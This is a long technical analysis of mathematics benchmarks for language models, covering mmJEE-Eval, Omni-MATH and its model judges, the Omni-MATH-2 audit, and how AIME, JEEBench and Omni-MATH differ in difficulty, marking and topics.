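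Even developers who focus on this exam may not use JEEBench. In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a model that PhysicsWallah, an Indian education company, built to help students prepare for JEE and similar exams. They tested it directly on JEE Main and JEE Advanced, and on AIME and several other benchmarks, but not on JEEBench. On exam questions, it did better than the open OpenAI model they started from and used up to 64% fewer tokens.

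During training, Rastogi and colleagues accepted a numerical answer within 1% of the reference, or within 0.01 if that was more generous. For a reference of 250, this allows answers from 247.5 to about 252.5, while JEEBench allows only 249.99 to 250.01. Training under the looser rule does little to reward the extra precision that JEEBench requires.

### mmJEE-Eval: diagrams, Hindi and newer papers

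mmJEE-Eval provides the best evidence from this exam about the strongest models. Mukherjee and Ghosh built it from the 2019 to 2025 exam papers, so it adds two years that JEEBench lacks. They kept the diagrams and included the Hindi version of each paper. Models receive every question as an image, even when it contains only text, and 30.3% of the questions require interpreting a figure.

One of their examples shows an error that JEEBench misses because it leaves out diagrams. In a question about light passing through glass, OpenAI's o3 did the mathematics correctly but assumed that the glass was equally thick throughout, although the figure shows wedge-shaped pieces.

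Mukherjee and Ghosh's set probably contains about 730 different problems. They report 1,460 questions, nearly three times as many as JEEBench, but they seem to count the English and Hindi versions separately. Every count in their breakdown by year and subject is even, and the 216 questions they list for 2019 are exactly twice the number in that year's exam.

Reference answers came from the official keys and from five coaching companies that publish solutions every year. All the sources agreed on 90.8% of the questions. Most of the disagreements involved numerical answers for which the official key accepts a range.

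Mukherjee and Ghosh tested 17 models between July and October 2025. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on the full set, 83.9%, averaged over ten runs. The best open model, Llama 4 Maverick, got 50.9%. These figures shouldn't go in the same column as JEEBench scores, because a model can lose points on this test by misreading an image, and the questions are split almost equally among subjects.

They also scored the models on the 2025 exam under the official marking rules, with and without a confidence threshold like the one used for GPT-4. This table shows some of the results, out of 360 marks.

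| Model | Marks | Marks with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −46 | −7 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | −21 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 118 | 129 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 259 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 254 | 285 |
| GPT-5 | 291 | 295 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 300 | 300 |

The threshold keeps a weak model's total from going negative, but it adds few marks for most strong models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception, with a gain of 31 marks. Penalties can also change which of two models ranks higher. On the 2025 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 77.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini 71.3%, yet without the threshold GPT-5-mini scored one mark more.

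The cutoff for human candidates that year was 74 marks, and the top score was 332, according to JEE (Advanced) (2025). Mukherjee and Ghosh correctly place the strongest models above the 90th percentile, but this understates the models' performance. In 2026, a score of 280 ranked 77th out of almost 180,000 candidates. Difficulty varies from year to year, but 300 marks in 2025 would still have been an outstanding result for a student.

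The Hindi versions test whether a model's ability depends on the language of the question. GPT-5 answered 7.0% of the 2025 questions correctly only in English and 3.6% only in Hindi. The gap was larger for the two Llama 4 models, which answered 17% to 19% correctly only in English and 9% to 10% only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better in Hindi.

Mukherjee and Ghosh also retested self-correction, which had failed to help GPT-4. They showed each model its own wrong solution, asked whether it contained an error and, if the model found one, asked for a correction. GPT-5 noticed about 20% of its errors and fixed 5.2%. They contrast this with GPT-5's pass@3 score of 100%, but that score appears to come from a sample of only 34 questions, because all the pass@3 and pass@5 scores in their table are multiples of 1/34.

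Mukherjee and Ghosh gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 254 marks on JEE Advanced 2025, or 285 with the threshold, but Outlook Business reported that ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, had given it 336.2, more than any human candidate scored. (The article says the model outperformed over a million people, but only 180,422 took the advanced exam. The larger number fits JEE Main.) The fractional mark suggests that ByteDance averaged several attempts, but averaging alone can't explain a gap of 82 marks. Differences in the prompt, reasoning settings, model version and how the questions were presented could all have contributed.

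## Omni-MATH: 4,428 problems from many contests

Omni-MATH contains 4,428 problems that Gao and colleagues collected in 2024 from more than 20 mathematics contests. Each problem comes with a reference answer, a written solution, a difficulty rating and one or more topic labels. AIME and JEEBench each draw on a single exam whose organizers chose answer formats that are easy to mark, but Omni-MATH answers have no common format and may be numbers, formulas, lists or sentences. An Omni-MATH score therefore depends much more on who or what marks the answers.

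### Collecting and filtering the problems

To choose which contests to include, Gao and colleagues surveyed contests around the world and sorted them into five levels by difficulty, scale and prestige. They then took problems from three kinds of source.

- **Contest pages.** Some contests, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), publish official problems and solutions. The researchers downloaded the PDFs and converted them to text with MathPix, a program that reads printed formulas.
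- **The AoPS wiki.** Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) is an online community for contest mathematics, and its wiki has solutions that the community accepts as correct. The researchers dropped entries explained only by video. They also left out all AMC and AIME problems on purpose, so a tester can report AIME and Omni-MATH results side by side without counting the same problems twice.
- **The AoPS forum.** Any user can post a solution here, and many are wrong. The researchers looked for posts with a hidden section marked as a solution or with a boxed final answer, and GPT-4 rewrote the solutions in a standard layout. They kept a problem only if they could collect at least three answers to it and the answers agreed.

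| Source | Collected | After automatic filters | After human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest pages | 3,750 | 3,596 | 3,242 |
| AoPS wiki | 8,575 | 298 | 298 |
| AoPS forum | 17,502 | 1,100 | 888 |
| Total | 29,827 | 4,994 | 4,428 |

Three forum users can make the same mistake, or copy it from each other, so the forum problems needed the closest human check. Four graduate students each reviewed 550 of the 1,100 problems, so that two people checked every problem. After removing the cases where the checks disagreed, the researchers sampled 150 problems and found 146 correct. If that rate holds for all 888 forum problems, about 24 of them have a wrong reference answer.

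The annotators also removed proof questions and questions with several parts, because neither kind can be graded by checking a single final answer. Two annotators then read all the remaining problems and removed another 53. A later audit still found more than 100 proof questions in the finished set.

### What "Olympiad level" covers

Most of the problems in Omni-MATH come from contests that are not olympiads, although Gao and colleagues describe it as an Olympiad-level benchmark. The table groups the sources by the five levels from the original survey.

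| Level | Main sources | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading international contests | IMO with its shortlists and longlists (308), Putnam (101) | 477 | 10.8% |
| Hard national and international contests | USA Mathematical Olympiad (133), Chinese team selection tests (106) | 336 | 7.6% |
| Intermediate contests | Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad (85), Tournament of Towns (55), many smaller olympiads | 645 | 14.6% |
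| National competitions | HMMT (2,281), Yau Contest (7) | 2,288 | 51.7% |
| Introductory contests | Fermat (232), Pascal (249), Cayley (201) | 682 | 15.4% |

The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a US student contest with short exact answers, supplies 51.5% of the set. Another 15.4% comes from the Pascal, Cayley and Fermat contests, which Canadian schools offer to students in grades 9 to 11. The IMO supplies 7.0%, including problems from its longlists and shortlists. Countries proposed these problems, but the organizers didn't use most of them.

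The overall score therefore mainly reflects performance on HMMT and the Canadian contests. A model that solved 95% of those problems and only half of the others would score about 80%. The data file records the source of every problem, so anyone interested specifically in olympiad problems can filter for them.

Olympiad problems also change when only the answer counts. Most olympiads ask for proofs, so Omni-MATH can use only the questions with short answers, such as those that say "find all" or ask "how many". One of them asks for every positive integer $m$ for which there is a prime $p$ that does not divide $n^m - m$ for any integer $n$.

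A few small cases are easy to check:

- For $m=1$, no prime works, because $n-1$ is zero when $n=1$ and every prime divides zero.
- For $m=2$, the prime 3 works. Squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 3, never 2.
- For $m=3$, the prime 7 works. Cubes leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 6 on division by 7, never 3.
- For $m=4$, the prime 5 works. Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 5, never 4.

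After these checks, it is easy to guess correctly that every $m$ except 1 has the property. The hard part is proving that a suitable prime exists for every $m$ greater than 1. The case where $m$ is prime was Problem 6 at the 2003 IMO, where students had to write a proof. On Omni-MATH, a model that checks four small cases and guesses the answer earns the same point as one that proves it.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, a 2026 paper, makes this objection more generally, listing Omni-MATH among the benchmarks that may not test mathematical reasoning, however hard their problems are. The objection is strongest for converted proof problems like the one above. It is weaker for HMMT problems, whose writers intended them to be marked by final answer and so had a reason to avoid answers that are easy to guess.

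### Difficulty and topic labels

The difficulty ratings follow the AoPS scale, on which the easiest contest problems rate about 1 and the hardest 10. Gao and colleagues used the AoPS rating for contests that already had one. For the rest, they gave GPT-4o the problem, its solution, the contest's name and a long list of rated examples, and asked for a rating in steps of 0.5. Because GPT-4o saw the contest's name, some of its ratings may reflect the contest's reputation more than the problem. Still, models generally score lower on problems rated harder.

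Testers often group the ratings into four tiers, but the boundaries vary, so a "tier 4" score means little unless the tester says where the tier begins. Gao and colleagues split the scale at 3, 5 and 7 in their paper, but their project page lists the same scores under headings that split it at 3, 5 and 8. A later audit, *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), used quartiles, so each tier holds about a quarter of the problems.

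Gao and colleagues built a topic tree with more than 33 branches from the contents of two well-known guides to contest problem-solving. GPT-4o also placed each problem on up to three of these branches, so the topic totals add up to more than 4,428.

Some of the labels are debatable. One problem from the Chinese national olympiad, rated 7, puts the numbers from 1 to $p^2$ into a $p \times p$ grid, where $p$ is prime. A move adds 1 to every number in a row or column, or subtracts 1 from each. The question is how many starting grids can reach all zeros, and the answer is $2(p!)^2$. This is a counting problem whose solution needs almost no group theory, but GPT-4o classified it as algebra, under group theory, so a tester who looked only at discrete mathematics would miss it.

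### Why the answers need a model judge

The reference answer to the problem about $n^m - m$ is "$m \neq 1$", and one model answered "all integers $m \geq 2$". A program that compared these as algebraic expressions would mark the model wrong. They are equivalent only because the question restricts $m$ to positive integers, so the marker has to read the question as well as the two answers.

In a random sample of 200 Omni-MATH problems, Gao and colleagues found that 148 had answers a program could easily extract, such as a number or a single formula. The other 52 had answers that were harder to extract because they were functions, groups of formulas or free text.

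Omni-MATH used GPT-4o to judge responses. GPT-4o received the problem, the reference answer and the model's response. It found the final answer in the response and decided whether it was equivalent to the reference answer. It was instructed to treat the reference answer as always correct and to ignore the model's working.

The choice of marker made a large difference to o1-mini's score. The researchers marked one set of its answers with both GPT-4o and a program that used algebra software. GPT-4o accepted 2,598 answers, and the program rejected 545 of those. o1-mini would have scored 58.7% with GPT-4o as the marker and 47.9% with the program.

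To check GPT-4o's marking, Gao and colleagues had graduate students mark 100 responses from three models, with two students on each response. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the students' on 98% of the responses. The match was 86% for Omni-Judge, a smaller open model that the team trained as a cheaper judge. Omni-Judge is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 17,600 of GPT-4o's verdicts.

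With a sample of only 100, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 93% to 99% for GPT-4o and 78% to 92% for Omni-Judge. None of the three models in the sample was a reasoning model, so the test is weak evidence of how accurately either judge grades answers from the much stronger models that came later.

### How judge errors change a score

Suppose that a judge gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whether the answer is right or wrong, and that a model's true accuracy is $a$. The judge accepts most of the right answers and a few of the wrong ones, so the measured score is

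$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With Omni-Judge's error rate of 14%, a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score

$$0.95 \times 0.86 + 0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.817 + 0.007 = 0.824$$

A model that solves 95% of the problems would thus appear to fail more than one in six. A model that got everything right would score only 86%. With GPT-4o's error rate of 2%, the 95% model would score 93.2%.

The same errors raise weak models' scores. A model with a true accuracy of 20% would score about 28%, because the judge would accept 14% of its many wrong answers. The errors move all scores towards the middle of the scale, so a true lead of 5 points between two models appears as 3.6.

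Real judges don't make both kinds of mistake at the same rate. If $f$ is the share of right answers that the judge rejects and $g$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the measured score becomes

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)g$$

$f$ matters most for a strong model, and $g$ matters most for a weak one. We can estimate both for Omni-Judge from the audit described below.

### Omni-MATH-Rule: the part that a program can mark

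Gao and colleagues made a subset called Omni-MATH-Rule for testers who don't want to use a model as a judge. It contains 2,821 problems that a program can mark reliably. To build it, they first removed every problem on which GPT-4o and the program disagreed when marking o1-mini's answers. They then used strict pattern rules to remove problems with complicated answers, which left 2,925. Two PhD students reviewed these and kept the ones they both considered safe for a program to mark.

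Scores on the subset are close to those on the full set, and seven models finished in the same order on both.

| Model | Omni-MATH-Rule, marked by program | Omni-MATH, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 62.2% | 60.5% |
| o1-preview | 51.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 30.5% |

Only one of the seven models, o1-mini, scored higher on the subset. It was also the model whose answers helped decide which problems went in, so the selection may have favored it slightly. The effect is small, and the subset is a good choice for most comparisons. It leaves out a third of the problems, including many with unusual answers, but anyone can repeat the marking exactly.

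### The launch results

When Gao and colleagues published Omni-MATH in October 2024, o1-mini scored highest, at 60.5%, ahead of o1-preview, an early version of o1, at 52.6%. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, scored highest among models without long reasoning, at 36.2%. GPT-4o scored 30.5%.

The cap of 4,096 tokens on o1-mini also applied to o1-preview, and the other models had 2,048. Even 4,096 tokens is a severe limit for a reasoning model. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, ran o3-mini, a successor to o1-mini, on all 4,428 problems. At its medium setting, o3-mini still solved about half of the problems on which it used more than roughly 12,000 reasoning tokens, and at its high setting, about half of those on which it used more than about 30,000. A cap of 4,096 would have cut off all of these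 solutions.

Gao and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen2.5-Math-72B by generating many solutions and having a scoring model choose the best. Accuracy was 36.3% with 8 solutions to choose from and 36.0% with 256, so the additional solutions didn't help. There was often a correct solution among them, but the scoring model couldn't recognize it. In a separate test on 500 problems, the share with at least one correct solution rose from 40.8% with one attempt to 67.2% with 32.

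GPT-4o also checked the models' solutions step by step. Among the strongest models, most of the faulty steps were errors of logic, and considerably fewer were calculation errors. On JEEBench, GPT-4's most common error was failing to recall a relevant fact. This difference is plausible because contest problems need less specialized knowledge than JEE Advanced, but a model classified the errors on Omni-MATH, whereas people classified them on JEEBench.

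### What the Omni-MATH-2 audit found

In January 2026, Ballon and colleagues published Omni-MATH-2, a revised version of the whole set. A PhD-level mathematician read every problem twice, checking whether it gave enough information to solve it and whether a final answer alone could fully answer it. The revision changed 647 problem statements (14.6%), often only to fix typesetting, and flagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary marking. A problem can have more than one flag.

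| Flag | Problems | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 115 | The reference answer is something like "Yes, proven", so the judge has nothing to compare |
| Image | 61 | The original problem had a figure, which is usually missing |
| Estimation | 54 | The contest gave points for closeness, but the judge wants the exact value |
| Should delete | 25 | The problem is empty, repeated, gives away its own answer or isn't a real question |

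Models can lose points on these problems for sensible responses. GPT-5 identified 28 of the 61 image problems as lacking enough information, and the auditors agreed, but Omni-Judge marked 27 of those responses wrong. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's rules but received zero. A model that earned nothing on the 247 flagged problems could score at most 94.4% on the original set.

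One of the "should delete" problems asks for the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem statement at the November 2023 HMMT. Nobody could work this out without the contest papers, yet GPT-5 answered correctly, which hints that it had seen them.

Removing the flagged problems leaves a subset of 4,181, called Omni-MATH-2-Filtered. Ballon and colleagues ran five models on it and marked the answers with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements to see which judge was right.

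In 14 of the 100 cases, the data was at fault. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m,n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The reference lists only (2,1), (3,1), (1,2) and (1,3), but (9,2) also works, because $9 \times 2 - 1 = 17$ divides $9^2 + 2^2 = 85$. There are infinitely many such pairs. GPT-5 described all of them correctly, but GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to trust the reference, marked the answer wrong. The audit didn't check reference answers systematically, so Omni-MATH-2 still contains errors of this kind.

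In the remaining cases, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. Its usual error was misjudging whether two answers were equivalent. In one case, the two answers were the same fraction, simplified differently.

The 96.4% is a share of only the cases where the judges disagreed, which were about 8% of GPT-5's answers. If the 100 sampled cases are typical, Omni-Judge made a clear mistake on about 6.5% of GPT-5's answers, less than half of the 14% in the original test. This estimate excludes any mistakes that both judges made.

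In the published totals, GPT-5 scored 84.5% with GPT-5 mini as judge and 83.5% with Omni-Judge, a difference of only about 44 answers. Since the two judges disagreed on 338 answers, Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini was right each time, Omni-Judge rejected about 5% of the right answers and accepted about 23% of the wrong ones, and these errors almost cancelled out in GPT-5's score.

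They don't cancel for a weak model, which gives many more wrong answers. In *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) tested a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 Omni-MATH problems, three times each. It scored 16.7% when a recent Gemini model judged the harder cases and 35.6% with Omni-Judge. Answer format may explain part of the gap, since the researchers asked for the final answer after a row of hash signs and the Omni-MATH judging prompt is written for a boxed one. But a judge that accepts many wrong answers would produce the same pattern.

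Ettifouri and colleagues tested whether their method of interrupting unproductive reasoning helped the model. The method lowered the score by 0.07 points under both judges. A comparison between two versions of one model can be valid even with a bad judge, because the judge's errors affect both versions alike, but the absolute scores are unreliable.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The official leaderboard stops at models from September 2024, so later scores come from separate papers with their own settings and judges. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, which describes two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models from Microsoft, has the fullest set of scores from early 2025. The table below gives some of its results, most of them averaged over several runs.

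| Model | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.4% | 85.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 78.0% | 81.9% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 82.5% | 74.6% |
| o1 | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| o1-mini | 54.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 54.6% |

With its high setting, o3-mini beats DeepSeek-R1 by 12 points on AIME 2025 but trails it by 10 on Omni-MATH. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* attributes this reversal to OpenAI's models struggling with discrete mathematics and geometry, a weakness that a broader set of problems exposes.

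Another possible reason is a fault in the testing, such as requests that timed out. The Omni-MATH score for o3-mini has a standard deviation of 5.1 points between runs, while the other models in the table have 1 point or less where the report gives a figure. With 4,428 problems, chance alone can't produce much more than 0.75 points, so something probably went wrong in at least one run. If so, the true score is likely to be higher.

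The figure for o1-mini also needs care. It is almost certainly the 2024 result carried over, because it matches the launch score to the decimal place and, unlike the results the Microsoft team produced itself, has no standard deviation. That would mean it still reflects the cap of 4,096 tokens, which the table does not mention.

The Ballon audit provides scores for five models from late 2025, all on the same 4,181 cleaned problems.

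| Model | Judged by GPT-5 mini | Judged by Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks third with Omni-Judge and first with the other judge. Omni-Judge lowered Gemini's score by 6.5 points but left Kimi K2 Thinking's unchanged, so the judge's error rate depends on how a model writes its answers, and applying the same correction to every model would not fix the scores. The judges also disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, which are the most useful for comparing strong models.

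The GPT-5 mini column is the better guide, but it doesn't rank the models at their best. GPT-5 ran at medium effort, Gemini 3 Pro ran at high effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a reasoning budget of 25,000 tokens. The column's scores also can't be compared with those in the early 2025 table, because the judges, the settings and some of the problems were different. For example, DeepSeek-R1's 85.0% in the earlier table doesn't show that it is better than its successor V3.2, which scored 83.0% in the later one.

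Researchers still used the set in the second half of 2026, mostly to study methods rather than to rank the leading models. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) builds mock exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions from Omni-MATH problems rated 5 or below, to test whether models spend their reasoning on the questions that need it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) uses the 4,181 cleaned problems to study how models respond to one another's criticism, and describes the benchmark as far from saturated. That may be true for small models, but it was already doubtful for the best ones in January 2026, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.9% on the same problems and wrong reference answers accounted for an unknown part of the remaining 10%.

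## How the three sets differ in difficulty and topics

AIME and Omni-MATH overlap in difficulty more than their descriptions suggest. JEEBench is hard to place on the same scale, partly because "difficulty" can mean how few people solve a problem, how hard experts rate it, or how often models fail on it.

### Three meanings of difficulty

How people perform on a problem is the most direct measure of its difficulty. Po-Shen Loh's *AMC & AIME Problems by Difficulty* rates every AMC and AIME problem from people's attempts, using a system similar to chess's Elo ratings. In such a system, a problem's rating rises when a strong solver misses it and falls when a weak one solves it.

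But human results also depend on the time allowed. AIME allows students 12 minutes per question, while JEE Advanced has 100 to 120 questions in six hours, or about three to three and a half minutes each. Candidates may miss a JEE question only because they ran out of time, and such a miss is little evidence of how a model will do on it.

Expert scales are meant to set such differences aside. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* tells contributors to give more weight to problem-solving than to technical skill. It also warns that many of the ratings are not directly comparable, because the contests have different rules. Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, has a finer scale for olympiad problems. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) rates problems in steps of 5, in practice from 0 to 50, and warns that the ratings are subjective.

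Model failure rates are easy to measure, but they change with every new model and don't always follow human difficulty ratings. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) tested six models on problems in the style of the Putnam, a US contest for undergraduates. It reports that the models did better on level 4 problems than on level 3, although levels 5 and 6 were much harder for them. It suggests that people may give high ratings to problems that need long calculations or a lot of recall, which models handle well.

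*M3Kang* (2026) compares models with more than 68,000 students aged 10 to 18 who took the 2024 Kangaroo contest in Catalonia. Most models did better at the higher difficulty levels on problems with pictures, but their accuracy tended to fall as difficulty rose on text-only problems. This gives some reason to expect that problems rated harder for people are also harder for models in AIME, JEEBench and Omni-MATH, which consist almost entirely of text.

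### AIME and Omni-MATH on the AoPS scale

AoPS Wiki rates the difficulty of AIME questions in two places on the same page, its general description of the scale and its list of contests. The table gives the usual rating for each question.

| AIME question | General scale | Contest list |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7–9 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 11–12 | 5 | 5 |
| 13 | 5 | 6 |
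| 14–15 | 6 | 6 |

The average rating for a paper is about 4.0 on the general scale and 4.3 on the contest list. A question's rating can differ from the usual one for its position. For example, question 7 of the 2017 AIME II is rated 3.5. It asks how many integers $k$ from −500 to 500 give the equation $\log(kx) = 2\log(x+2)$ exactly one real solution.

Removing the logarithms gives $x^2 + (4-k)x + 4 = 0$. If $k$ is negative, both roots are negative and their product is 4, so exactly one is above −2, as the logarithm requires. This gives 500 values of $k$. Among the others, only $k=8$ works, because both roots are then 2. The answer is 501.

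Omni-MATH has a wider range of difficulty, with both easier and harder problems. *Precise but Uncoupled* reports how many of the 4,181 problems in the cleaned set are at each difficulty level. The levels are grouped into bands here.

| Level | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 653 | 16% |
| 4–5 | 2,184 | 52% |
| 6–7 | 855 | 20% |
| 8–10 | 489 | 12% |

Omni-MATH problems have an average difficulty level of about 4.9, less than one level above a typical AIME question. Only 847 problems, about a fifth of the set, are at level 7 or higher, beyond the hardest AIME questions.

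Papers round fractional difficulty ratings differently, so their counts for a single level may not be comparable. *Precise but Uncoupled* puts 20 problems at level 3. Gao and colleagues round up, so 2.25 becomes 3, and their published percentages for that level are consistent with 198 problems.

### Where JEEBench fits

JEEBench has no AoPS ratings, so GPT-4's results from 2023 are the best way to compare its difficulty with that of the other sets. GPT-4 scored about 60% on MATH and 20% on JEEBench mathematics. Both scores come from samples of only 50 questions, but the margins of error, roughly 14 and 11 points, are too small to explain a 40-point gap. GPT-4 also scored close to 20% on the full set of JEEBench mathematics questions. Multiple-choice options and partial credit should have helped GPT-4 on JEEBench, so the real gap may be wider.

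Gao and colleagues placed MATH at about level 2 on the AoPS scale. JEEBench mathematics was clearly harder than MATH for GPT-4, but results from one old model aren't enough to tell how many levels harder. The scale also may not suit the JEE. A JEE question can be difficult because it needs a long integration or a half-remembered formula, and the scale gives less weight to that kind of technical skill.

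Human scores are also a poor guide to whether the JEE or the AIME is harder. Arora and colleagues estimate that a JEE candidate needed about 97 of 360 marks (27%) to reach the top 10% in 2023, while the median AIME entrant in 2025 answered 6 of 15 questions correctly (40%). But JEE candidates had far less time per question and lost marks for wrong answers, and the two exams draw on different groups of students.

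### Do Omni-MATH's labels match its results?

If the labels measured how hard problems are for models, accuracy should fall steadily with each harder level. The table shows the scores Gao and colleagues reported in 2024.

| Level | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 51.0% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 72.7% |
| 5 | 20.7% | 58.0% |
| 6 | 18.3% | 51.1% |
| 7 | 23.1% | 47.0% |
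| 8 | 21.8% | 44.8% |
| 9 | 16.0% | 45.4% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Omni-MATH's difficulty labels separate easier problems from harder ones well up to level 5. Above that, o1-mini's score falls much more slowly and then levels off, and GPT-4o's is nearly flat from level 5 to level 8. Level 10 has only 16 problems, and each model solved two of them.

Gao and colleagues checked the labels by grouping the problems into four tiers and adding up each model's fall in accuracy from one tier to the next. They counted at most 25 points per step and subtracted twice the size of any rise. Every model had a positive total, which they took as support for the labels, but most of that total comes from the fall after the easiest tier. GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 68.4% to 25.0% there, which counts as the full 25 points, and its other two steps add only 9. Four of the 13 models tested without extra computation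 scored higher on tier 3 than on tier 2 and still had positive totals.

One likely reason for the flat stretch is that olympiad problems are rated by how hard it is to write a proof, whereas Omni-MATH marks only the final answer. A 2018 IMO problem, rated 9.5 on the AoPS page, is an extreme case. The task is to determine whether a triangle of numbers with 2,018 rows, in which each number is the difference between the two below it, can contain every whole number from 1 up to its number of entries. The answer is no, and a random guess between yes and no would be marked correct half the time.

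The type of problem also changes as the level rises. AoPS Wiki rates most HMMT rounds between 3.5 and 6, and HMMT's exact answers are hard to guess. The higher levels are mainly olympiad problems, so comparing level 5 with level 8 partly means comparing HMMT with olympiads.

Omni-MATH problems are easier for GPT-4o and o1-mini than AIME questions with the same rating. If they were equally hard, then on the general AoPS scale the models' Omni-MATH scores by level would predict about 36% on an AIME paper for GPT-4o and 70% for o1-mini. Their actual scores on AIME 2025 were 11.7% and 54.8%. Guessable answers, generous labels and exposure to older problems could all contribute to the gap. The token caps in the Omni-MATH test can't explain it, because they would have lowered the Omni-MATH scores.

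Omni-MATH's difficulty labels help predict how later models perform. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning models used more tokens on problems with higher ratings and still solved fewer of them. But *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* calls the labels noisy and imperfect, and *Precise but Uncoupled* warns against treating them as a smooth scale of difficulty for models. A tester can reasonably report levels 1 to 5 separately, but should combine levels 6 to 9 into one or two bands. Level 9 has about 160 problems, so chance alone can move its score by several points.

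### Success by rating in the 2025 contests

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, looked at the same relationship on newer problems from the 2025 AIME, USAMO and IMO. It used AoPS ratings for the AIME questions and Chen's scale to rate the olympiad problems 7, 8 or 9. Most of the model scores came from MathArena. The analysis dates from the second half of 2025 and covers models up to OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August.

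| Rating | Problems | What models had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AIME questions 1–13 | Several models scored above 95% at each rating |
| 6 | AIME questions 14–15, four in all | GPT-5 scored 69% and solved each at least once in four attempts |
| 7 | Five USAMO and IMO problems | At least one model solved each of them |
| 8 | Four USAMO and IMO problems | Experimental models solved the two from the IMO; xAI reported that its Grok 4 Heavy solved the two from the USAMO |
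| 9 | Two problems, one from each olympiad | No model solved either |

Epoch AI attributes the remaining gap at rating 6 to unreliability rather than inability, since GPT-5 could solve all four problems but didn't do so every time. GPT-5's overall score of 95.0% on AIME 2025 amounts to six misses in 120 attempts, and its 69% on the last two questions of each paper amounts to five misses in 16. If both figures come from the same runs, all but one of its misses were on those four problems, so most of an AIME paper did little to separate the best models of 2025.

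Four AIME questions are a small sample, so Epoch AI also checked the 15 problems in the harder half of an HMMT contest, which are rated 5.5 to 6. GPT-5 scored 78% on the HMMT problems, which is consistent with its AIME result.

The marking changes from final answers to proofs between ratings 6 and 7. That may help explain why GPT-5 solved neither of the two problems rated 9, while o1-mini, a much weaker model, had scored 45% at level 9 of Omni-MATH a year earlier. But Epoch AI also gave a public version of Google's Deep Think two 2024 IMO problems with easily checked answers, one rated 8 and one rated 9, and it failed both in all ten attempts. This is some evidence against the explanation, because it shows that an easily checked answer doesn't always make an olympiad problem easy.

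Rating 9 has only three problems, and the models are now more than a year old. Their zero score in 2025 is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

### What topics each set covers

| Set | Topics | Calculus |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | Algebra (9), combinatorics (9), geometry (8), number theory (6) | Not required |
| JEEBench mathematics (236) | Algebra, combinatorics, conic sections, three-dimensional geometry and others | Differential and integral calculus, differential equations |
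| Omni-MATH (4,428) | Algebra, number theory, geometry, discrete mathematics, applied mathematics, precalculus | Included, but a small part |

The AIME counts come from Balunovic and colleagues, who classified the problems by hand. The counts add up to 32 because some problems have two labels. Solving one more problem raises a model's algebra score by 11 points or its number theory score by 17, so a single year's AIME provides very little evidence of a model's strengths by topic.

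Arora and colleagues list calculus, differential equations, conic sections and three-dimensional geometry as topics that JEEBench adds to those in MATH. These topics are a standard part of preparing for an engineering degree, and a model could do very well on AIME without being tested on most of them.

Omni-MATH covers all these areas, but unevenly. Ballon and colleagues count 1,876 algebra problems in the cleaned set and 203 in calculus and precalculus together, so a weakness in calculus would barely lower a model's overall score.

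### Accuracy by topic

Discrete mathematics was the weakest topic for every model in Omni-MATH's 2024 results. In MathArena's tests on four final-answer contests from 2025, models generally did worst on combinatorics and geometry.

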